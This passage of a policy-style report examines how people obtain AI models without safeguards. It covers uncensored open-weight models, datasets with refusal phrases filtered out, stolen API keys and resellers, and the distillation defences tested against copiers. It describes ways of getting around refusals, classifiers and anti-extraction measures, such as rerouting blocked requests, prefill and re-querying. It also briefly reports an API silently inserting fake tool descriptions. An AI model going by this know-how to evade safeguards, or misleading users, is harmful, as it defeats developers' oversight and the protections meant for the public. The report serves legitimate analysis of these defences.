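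10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts only models deliberately altered to refuse less. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. An AI model sorted them and nobody checked its accuracy, so these figures are rough too.

Most people who use these models are not obviously criminals. Lin and colleagues looked for websites that advertised unrestricted chatbots and identified the models behind 65 of them, and 52 of those sites (80%) used at least one uncensored open-weight model. Sexual role play was the most common service, on 37 sites, while 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that used or recommended an altered model. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous.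 Because 10a Labs searched for applications connected with uncensored models, its count can't show how popular those models are compared with jailbreaks or stolen accounts.

The people who build these applications seem to choose models more for convenience than for ability. One family of altered models, Dolphin, powers 30% of the applications that 10a Labs found, mainly because the popular program Ollama can download and run it with a single command. Models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, make up 41% of the altered models and their copies. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. Most of that growth came before a new tool automated the removal of refusals and nearly quadrupled the monthly output of altered models. If a larger supply of free models made so little difference, these developers are unlikely to bother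 extracting another one.

Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including versions of GPT and Claude, so it was well placed to collect their answers. But when it wanted a chatbot that rarely refused requests, it also turned to an open-weight model, and paid Dolphin's creator to alter one from the French company Mistral. Venice reports that the resulting chatbot refuses 2.2% of requests.

Training a model on another model's answers, with the refusals deleted, comes close to extracting a model to remove its safeguards. Lin and colleagues found 161 data sets from which somebody had deleted refusals and similar material, and 183 models trained on such data. They also found the scripts that did this for 12 of the data sets. The scripts searched for 227 phrases, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot", and deleted any conversation that contained one. ChatGPT used to refuse in similar words,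 so some of the answers probably came from ChatGPT or a model trained on its output.

The people who deleted the refusals were editing existing data sets, so they did not have to query the original model. A model trained on the remaining answers would be a copy with the refusals deliberately left out, as one would expect from somebody who wants no safeguards, but whoever first collected the answers may only have wanted a good chatbot.

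### Stolen keys and resellers

Members of cybercrime forums have mostly adopted mainstream AI products rather than tools made for crime, according to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which studied 97,895 AI-related threads from November 2022 to December 2025. Until late 2024, sellers advertised "Dark AI" chatbots on most of the major forums, and many members asked for free access, but hardly anyone discussed whether the chatbots had proved useful. The study doesn't give the share of members who used open-weight models, stolen accounts or resold access.

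Hughes and colleagues judge that essentially nobody in this underground could develop a leading model. This only partly explains why they don't extract one, because copying a model takes far less skill and money than developing one. Jahan and Sun, for example, copied a medical model for about $12.

Anthropic's September report describes people who misused Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. The table gives seven of its cases. Everyone in it used Claude itself, not a copy.

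| Who | How they reached Claude | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data for ransom | API keys stolen from companies they had hacked | Used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations |
| A political hacker in Europe | Stolen API keys, for a month | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
| A Russian-speaking extortionist | API keys stolen from an AI vendor | Attacked about 30 AI companies in four days |
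| A Chinese studio that made deceptive dating apps | Resellers | Ran more than 4,700 fake personas |
| A platform for life scientists in countries where Claude is unavailable | Disguised connections through the United States | Sent requests that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model |
| A bird flu researcher in an unsupported country | Rented servers in the United States | Used weaker Claude models for planning and data analysis |
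| A scientist applying for a grant to study poxviruses | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Had Claude Opus 5 draft the application in about an hour |

A criminal with a stolen key can use a strong model at the victim's expense, and any suspicious activity appears under the victim's name. A private copy would be safe from bans, but it would usually be weaker, and its owner would have to pay to run it.

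The extortionist wanted a better model than the stolen keys could provide. They tried more than a dozen ways to break in and directly use a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic doesn't report why the extortionist wanted this version, but they may have expected more ability, fewer safeguards, or both.

In one of the biology cases, Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application that proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, on a virus that causes severe fever. The platform's developers then built a way to send such requests to a more permissive model. They clearly had some technical skill, but switching models was much easier than training one. Zhipu had made a similar choice when Claude Fable's safeguards spoiled its attempt to extract hacking skills.

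The bird flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because stronger Claude models blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave limited, mostly clerical help. As far as Anthropic reports, the researcher did not go through a reseller. The classifiers on a strong model did not block the poxvirus application, because it proposed to weaken a virus. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm.

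The dating studio could easily have trained a copy. Its personas sent about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, three times the number of examples DeepSeek used to copy R1. Anthropic doesn't report that the studio trained a model on them. The studio had little reason to want a version without safeguards, because its instructions looked like ordinary role play and Claude nearly always followed them.

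People also buy and sell stolen access. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, which somebody released on Telegram in August 2026. The data included thousands of valid session tokens, which let a stranger use an account without logging in. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign that hijacked poorly protected AI systems and resold access to them. Okta and Pillar both sell security products, so they have an interest in making the problem look large. But Anthropic also found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model, and sold their Claude log-ins to other resellers.

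None of this shows what share of criminals use stolen or resold access. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". It also can't see anyone who downloads an open-weight model and never uses Claude. Google saw government-backed hackers using Gemini, but it too could not have seen those who used something else.

### Why no documented case is only weak evidence

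None of these accounts involves a criminal or terrorist group extracting a model to strip its safeguards. Anthropic attributes all the distillation campaigns in its September report to AI developers. This is evidence that such extraction is not common, but a few groups could have done it unnoticed.

A thousand well-chosen examples were enough to train *s1*, and a busy customer sends that many requests in minutes. Someone with stolen keys could hide the queries even better. The political hacker in Anthropic's report rotated between stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own.

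A copy that stays on its owner's computer is harder still to find. 10a Labs searched public pages on Hugging Face and GitHub, and says it could not see private repositories or models that people host themselves. Even a published copy might go unrecognised, because the descriptions of 21% of the altered models gave no sign of how the maker had removed the refusals. A model trained on Claude's answers could be among them.

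The studies of forums and model repositories covered cybercriminals, hobbyists and software developers, so they do not show whether or how terrorist groups get models without safeguards.

The selection of notable cases matters less here than it does for estimating shares, because a criminal group extracting Claude to remove its safeguards would be extremely notable. Anthropic would also have a strong reason to publish such a case, since it has argued that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the safeguards. The fact that it has not published one is therefore some evidence that none has occurred, but only for extractions that it would have detected and understood.

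The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against many such extractions than against a few. Suppose outsiders discover 5% of them, each independently of the others. If 100 groups had extracted a model for this purpose, the chance that nobody discovered any of them would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. If only five groups had done it, the chance would be 77%. The 5% is a guess, and if the real rate is lower, even 100 cases could stay hidden.

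### Who gains from other people's copies

People who want an unrestricted model can download an extracted copy that a company has published and remove its refusals, without doing any extraction themselves.

The second half of this route is already in common use. According to 10a Labs, models of Chinese origin rose from 1% of new altered models and copies at the start of 2024 to 55% by the second quarter of 2025, and their share has stayed near half since then. Four fifths of these Chinese models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Venice sells an altered version of one of Zhipu's GLM models. Anthropic has accused both Alibaba and Zhipu of extraction, and says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

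These figures don't show that abilities taken from Claude have reached criminals. 10a Labs stopped counting in early March 2026, before the period covered by Anthropic's figures for Alibaba. Qwen's popularity also rose much earlier, and 10a Labs attributes it to the models' wide availability. Finding out what extraction contributed would require comparing the altered Qwen models with what Alibaba could have released without Claude.

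Extraction may mostly help people who want models without safeguards by giving them new abilities earlier. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If extraction brings an ability to open-weight models six months sooner, people who remove refusals from those models also get it that much sooner.

Those six months would matter most to users whose tasks are just beyond today's open-weight models, such as a skilled hacking group or a laboratory whose requests Claude refuses. Someone who wants sexual role play or a phishing email would gain much less, because small models that people already run on laptops can produce both.

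## Defences and whom they stop

Defences against extraction can stop or slow down only the people who query the original model and collect its answers. Someone who downloads a published Qwen model and removes its refusals does not query the original, so these defences affect them at most indirectly, by weakening or delaying the next published model.

### Answers that teach badly

The most ambitious idea is to give customers answers they can use but a copier can't learn from. Antidistillation sampling, or ADS, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this by changing how the original model picks each token. Normally the model picks token $v$ with probability $q(v)$. Under ADS, and leaving aside other sampling settings, the probability becomes

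$$\tilde q(v) \propto q(v)\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)}$$

where $\Delta(v)$ estimates how much worse a copy would get at real tasks if it trained on that token, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The developer doesn't know which model a copier will train, so it estimates $\Delta$ on a small stand-in. It nudges the stand-in's weights in the direction that makes it worse at the tasks, then checks which tokens the worsened version finds more probable.

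Suppose the original chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and $\lambda\Delta$ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The second token's weight rises from 0.4 to about 1.09, and its probability rises to 0.64. The reader loses nothing if both tokens lead to the right answer, but often they don't, and then the reader gets a worse answer too.

Two other methods have the same aim. DOGe retrains the original model to write answers of this kind itself. Trace rewriting leaves the model unchanged and edits its reasoning trace before the customer sees it.

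*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), by Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, reports that ADS reduced a copy's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by about 40%, while the original's own accuracy dropped by 20%. Making the original's answers more random also reduces both models' accuracy, but ADS reduces the copy's accuracy more for the same drop in the original's.

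That is still a very bad trade for a company with paying customers. An original model that used to solve 90 problems out of 100 would solve about 70, and customers could switch to a competitor whose model still solves 90.

### What counts as breaking a defence

The 40% also assumes a rather passive copier, who sends each prompt once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon and colleagues found that most tests of such defences make this assumption. They argue that a claim about a defence means little until it specifies three things about the copier:

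- the query budget $Q$, which is the number of requests they can send
- the data budget $D$, which is the number of different prompts they have
- the interface, meaning what the service lets them do and see, such as whether it shows probabilities or summarises reasoning

The two budgets differ because good prompts are hard to write in large numbers, while sending the same prompt again costs only the fee.

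Libon and colleagues then repeated the original test of ADS with a more active copier. They used the same 5,231 problems and the same models, a 7-billion-parameter original and a 3-billion-parameter copy. They focused on settings where the original still solved at least 70% of the problems.

Their first change was to clean the data. ADS often makes the model being copied repeat itself, and a copier can delete the repeated passages without sending another query or knowing that the defence exists. In the original test, the stronger ADS settings had left the copy worse than the base model it started from. Once the repeated passages were deleted, training on the answers improved the base model at every setting.

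When the copier could also ask again after a wrong answer, with twice as many queries as prompts, a copy trained under the three weakest settings was almost as good as one trained on unaltered answers. The damage to the copy could therefore be 40% or only a few percent, depending just on the copier's assumed budget.

A developer could limit how often people repeat a question, but the limit would have to leave room for honest customers, who ask again when they get a wrong answer, and ADS gives them more wrong answers. If every attempt has a 70% chance of success, a customer needs $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ attempts per problem on average, or about 7,500 queries for the 5,231 problems. The real average would be higher, because some problems are much harder than others. Strengthening the defence therefore forces the developer to allow more repeated questions, which a copier can use too. By interpolating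 between the budgets they had tested, Libon and colleagues estimated that, at the stronger settings, a copier with the same allowance as an honest customer would recover nearly everything ADS was supposed to take away.

Finally, they changed the interface to allow "prefill", a feature of some services that lets the user write the opening words of the model's answer. Starting every answer with the word "First" raised the copy's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. With the larger query budgets, this gain cancelled the effect of ADS almost completely at all the settings they concentrated on. DeepSeek's API offers prefill, while Anthropic removed it from Claude with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

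These experiments cover one defence, small models and school mathematics. Asking again also works only if the copier can tell which answers are wrong, which is easy for a sum or a program with tests but harder for legal analysis. Libon and colleagues did not test ADS on a service that summarises its reasoning, where the copier would see much less of the altered text. But *The Distillation Game*, the model of a contest between developer and copier mentioned earlier, gives a similar result. A copier who gives more weight to the most instructive traces loses much less to these defences than one who treats all traces alike.

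Libon and colleagues think a defence that looks stronger than it is may be worse than none, because the developer stops looking for a better one. That seems too strong if the defence at least makes copying more expensive. Having to send twice as many queries, for example, would double the copier's bill.

A skilled team has the resources to do that, and Zhipu was already using Claude to clean up harvested traces, so altered answers mainly deter copiers with little money or patience.

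### Ten defences and six attacks

A defence can also work against one method of copying and fail against another. With this in mind, Liu and colleagues tested ten defences in the benchmark cited earlier for its comparison of extraction methods. The benchmark doesn't rank the defences together because they have different aims.

| When the defence acts | Defences | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
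| Before the original answers | MMD, PRADA, SEAT | Telling a copier's queries from ordinary ones |
| While it answers | ADS, DOGe, Trace Rewriting | A weaker copy |
| While it answers, with a check later | ADFP, GINSEW, Radioactivity | A watermark that survives in the copy |
| After somebody has trained the copy | DuFFin | Telling copies from unrelated models |

To test the second group, Liu and colleagues trained two copies on answers to the same queries, one on clean answers and one on altered ones. They trained both the same way, so any difference between the copies comes from the alteration. The original was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and both copies started from a pretrained Qwen model with 7 billion.

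They found that the defences varied in effectiveness from one attack to another. The way the attacks work suggests some reasons. Model Leeching keeps only the final answer from each reply, so rewriting the reasoning might not affect it. It also wraps its queries in templates, which could make them easier to spot than SeqKD's, which come from an existing pool. So a developer who tests a defence only against SeqKD, the simplest attack, learns little about how well it would work against the others.

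Liu and colleagues tested the query detectors on separate batches of ordinary and extraction queries, which made detection easier than it would be in practice, where copiers mix the two. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and hid extraction among unrelated customers' requests.

### Watching accounts and traffic

By February 2026, Anthropic was using classifiers to look for patterns typical of extraction, including prompts that ask Claude to write out its reasoning, and other tools to look for coordinated accounts. It had also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

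Account bans and identity checks work better against large campaigns than small ones. A company that needs millions of answers has to keep replacing banned accounts, and each replacement costs money and gives investigators another clue. Identity checks do little against a stolen API key, because it belongs to a real customer who has already passed them.

OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for extraction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's November disclosure. The number rose sharply over the summer, but a count of bans doesn't show whether OpenAI got better at finding copiers or there were more of them.

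The September advisory from the American agencies recommends altering the answers given to suspected extractors. This would spare most customers the loss of quality that comes with ADS. But a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without any error message, and might never find out why. The developer would also need to identify the extractor first, which is harder than altering the answers.

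Anthropic may already have tried something similar. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of leaked Claude Code source code, which found that the API could add descriptions of made-up tools to a session without notifying the user. Anyone who trained a model on such sessions would be using partly false data.

### Hiding the reasoning

Summarising the reasoning trace removes some of the most useful training text but leaves the final answer intact. Anthropic's programming experiment suggests that this helps: copies trained on full reasoning scored 80.4%, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI's experiment is more relevant to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI trained two copies on a strong model's coding and defensive security work, then tested their hacking ability on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components, and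 SEC-bench Pro, another test of cyber ability. 日本時事新聞 gives the scores.

| Test and stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full reasoning helped in every row of the table, even though the original model had done only defensive work. Hiding the reasoning therefore gives a dangerous skill some protection from extraction, even when every request looks legitimate.

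A light round of reinforcement learning improved the copies more than training on full reasoning did. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the copy trained on summaries by 29.1 points. Before that, this copy had trailed the one trained on full reasoning by 11.8 points. Summaries will slow a company that can run its own reinforcement learning, but they probably won't stop it.

The table also shows only the results for the highest token limit, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count. When the limit was about 16,000, the copy trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against the other copy's 13.6%. Perhaps the other copy had learned to reason at greater length than the lower limit allowed.

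Developers have tried to hide models' reasoning before and failed. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes people who got the company's models to reproduce protected reasoning without breaking the encryption.

### How preserved thinking works

Claude Platform Docs' *Preserved thinking* describes a further protection in Anthropic's newer models. In a long conversation, a customer's software sends the earlier messages back to Claude with each new request. It can also send back Claude's earlier reasoning, in encrypted blocks that the customer can't read, so that Claude can continue from where it left off. This helps with long tasks, but it also gives a copier something to manipulate.

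When a block comes back, the API makes two checks:

1. It checks whether the current model may read the block. Claude Fable 5.1 can read reasoning from earlier models, for example, but earlier models can't read Fable 5.1's. If the model may not read the block, the API leaves it out.
2. It checks whether anything before the block has changed, including the instructions, the list of tools and the earlier messages. If something has, the API either rejects the request or drops that block and all later ones, depending on what the customer chose.

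The first check keeps new reasoning away from older models, which may have weaker protections. The second ties the reasoning to the conversation that produced it. O'Shei describes a similar rule at OpenAI that stops a user from changing the earlier conversation and then asking the model to explain its earlier reasoning.

The first check applies to every account, but the second still applies by default only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. On older accounts, the API enforces it only if the customer enables it in the request.

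OpenAI combines its version with classifiers that check prompts, answers and the values that a model passes to outside tools. It also trains its models to refuse attempts to extract their reasoning. In an internal test, six AI models acted as attackers and adapted to the replies they got. Their average success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, it fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

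Those are large improvements, but both the model and its defences changed between the two tests, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. As with ADS, the success rates depend on the attackers in the test as well as the defence. Even at 0.2%, a copier who could make a million attempts would succeed about 2,000 times, though the developer would have many chances to ban them along the way.

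### What Anthropic's field estimate counts

Anthropic's October post gives the only public estimate of how such measures have affected real copiers. Anthropic writes that early evidence suggests the data copiers harvest has fallen by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's more precise description of what fell, "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers". The measures include a two-stage classifier that detects attempts to extract reasoning, and Anthropic says it wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests.

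The estimate counts only the extraction that Anthropic can see on its own platform. Suppose copiers used to take 100 units of reasoning and Anthropic saw all of it. If they now take 5 units that it sees and 20 that it doesn't, the measured fall is 95% but the real fall is 75%. Copiers may also have moved to another developer, as Zhipu did when Claude Fable's safeguards hindered it. That would reduce the amount taken from Claude without reducing the total taken from all developers.

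Anthropic also acknowledges that no highly sophisticated, persistent attack has yet tested the measures. A rival with a lot to gain has a strong reason to mount one.

More importantly, the estimate counts harvested data and doesn't directly measure how capable the rivals' models are. An even 99% reduction in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would still leave about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to copy R1. These would also still contain final answers and summaries, which have some value.

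The *s1* experiment gives a rough idea of how much collecting fewer examples might weaken a copy. Cutting its training set by 98% removed most of the copy's gain when the remaining examples were random, but almost none when they were carefully chosen. A copier facing Anthropic's defences would probably get a result between these two, because choosing the best examples is harder when there are few to choose from.

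The defences may have hindered Chinese developers a lot or very little. Finding out would require comparing models trained before and after the defences took effect, but those models will differ in many other ways.

### What honest customers pay

Whether a false-positive rate below 0.1% is negligible depends on how common extraction is. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches every one. If it also blocks 0.1% of the other requests, a million requests would produce 1,000 correct blocks and 999 mistaken ones. Customers also pay for blocked requests, which Anthropic lists as a disadvantage. OpenAI's November disclosure does not include a false-positive rate.

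Preserved thinking can also break software that has nothing to do with copying. Many programs shorten old messages to save money, update the date in their instructions or add a tool halfway through a conversation. Any of these changes can invalidate Claude's earlier reasoning. People who use Claude through Anthropic's products don't need to do anything, but outside developers may have to redesign their software to add to a conversation without editing the earlier parts.

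Developers may not notice the problem. A developer with an old account can test the software and see no errors, while customers with newer accounts get them immediately. A program that switches from Fable 5.1 to a cheaper Claude model also loses Fable's reasoning while the cheaper model is answering.

OpenAI's customers face similar drawbacks if their software edits the conversation history. The model has to redo its reasoning, which takes longer, costs more and can make the answer worse. OpenAI offers its own tool for shortening a conversation without losing the reasoning that follows.

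Hidden reasoning also makes it harder to investigate mistakes. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, the blogger patrick (2026) looked for Claude's reasoning in the session logs on his computer and found only a long encrypted signature. He warns readers to remember this before promising anyone an audit trail. Access to the full text requires an enterprise agreement with Anthropic, so small firms are the most likely to go without it.

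Hiding a model's reasoning also deprives academic researchers of material for their work. Interconnects suggests that Google probably stopped showing Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation. Some prominent early research, including *s1*, had relied on those traces.

### Contracts, shared information and sanctions

Developers also try to stop extraction with rules. OpenAI's revised usage policies, which took effect on 20 November 2026, prohibit using its models or their answers to build a competing model, whether by writing training data, creating tasks, grading answers or selecting data. They also prohibit attempts to extract protected reasoning. The rules apply even to someone who does such work for another company and never trains a model, so they would cover the data vendors that allegedly sold transcripts to SenseTime. Anyone reselling direct access to OpenAI's models now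 needs approval, but a company that builds them into its own app does not.

Such terms give OpenAI clear grounds to ban an account or sue a company it can identify, but they are unlikely to deter a reseller who already uses false names and stolen cards.

Sharing information addresses the risk that, if only one developer improves its defences, copiers will move to another. Anthropic shares technical signs of extraction with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and OpenAI shares leads with other developers. OpenAI also recommends that companies save every successful attack, try it again whenever they change their defences, and agree with their partners on when to ban an account.

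The American government has so far mostly issued warnings and advice. The White House memorandum of April 2026, known as NSTM-4, named no company and imposed no penalty on copiers. The September advisory named six companies and advised developers, but it imposed no penalty either.

Sanctions would go further. In November OpenAI was still calling for a law that would let the government identify and sanction foreign organisations that extract American models' capabilities. It also supports tighter controls on chip exports. Sanctions could seriously hurt a company like Alibaba, which has customers and suppliers abroad, but a criminal group has much less to lose. Sanctions would also depend on correctly identifying who extracted the model's capabilities, which is difficult when several companies use the same resellers.

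### Which motives the defences affect

Most of these measures make extraction more expensive for a competitor, which fits what developers have seen. OpenAI attributes the core of the campaign it disrupted in September to people connected with Moonshot, a competitor. The table below omits people who only want a model without refusals, because they can download one without encountering any of these defences.

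The table includes three measures discussed in earlier sections: watermarks, tamper resistance and leaving dangerous material out of training. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above, and few of the defences have faced a determined attacker outside a laboratory.

| Defence | Does it raise a competitor's costs? | Does it protect a dangerous capability? | What does it do once a copy's weights are public? |
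|---|---|---|---|
| Altered answers | Somewhat; the copier has to clean data and ask again | Little against a skilled copier | Nothing |
| Traffic classifiers and bans | Yes, especially for large campaigns | Less, since a narrow skill may need few queries | Nothing |
| Identity checks and approval of resellers | Yes, by making accounts harder to get | Little against stolen keys | Nothing |
| Summaries and preserved thinking | Yes, by removing valuable training text | Partly; copies scored lower on hacking tests | Nothing |
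| Blocking or rerouting risky requests | Hardly, for ordinary coding | Yes, though harmless answers can still transfer some of it | Nothing |
| Terms of use and possible sanctions | Yes, for companies with business abroad | Little against criminals | They may punish the copier but can't recall the model |
| Watermarks | Only through the risk of exposure | No | They may help show where the copy came from |
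| Tamper resistance in an open-weight model | No | Only against owners who make little effort | It delays some changes, but determined owners defeat it |
| Leaving dangerous material out of an open-weight model | No | Yes, for factual knowledge more than for skills | It keeps working until an owner supplies the missing knowledge |
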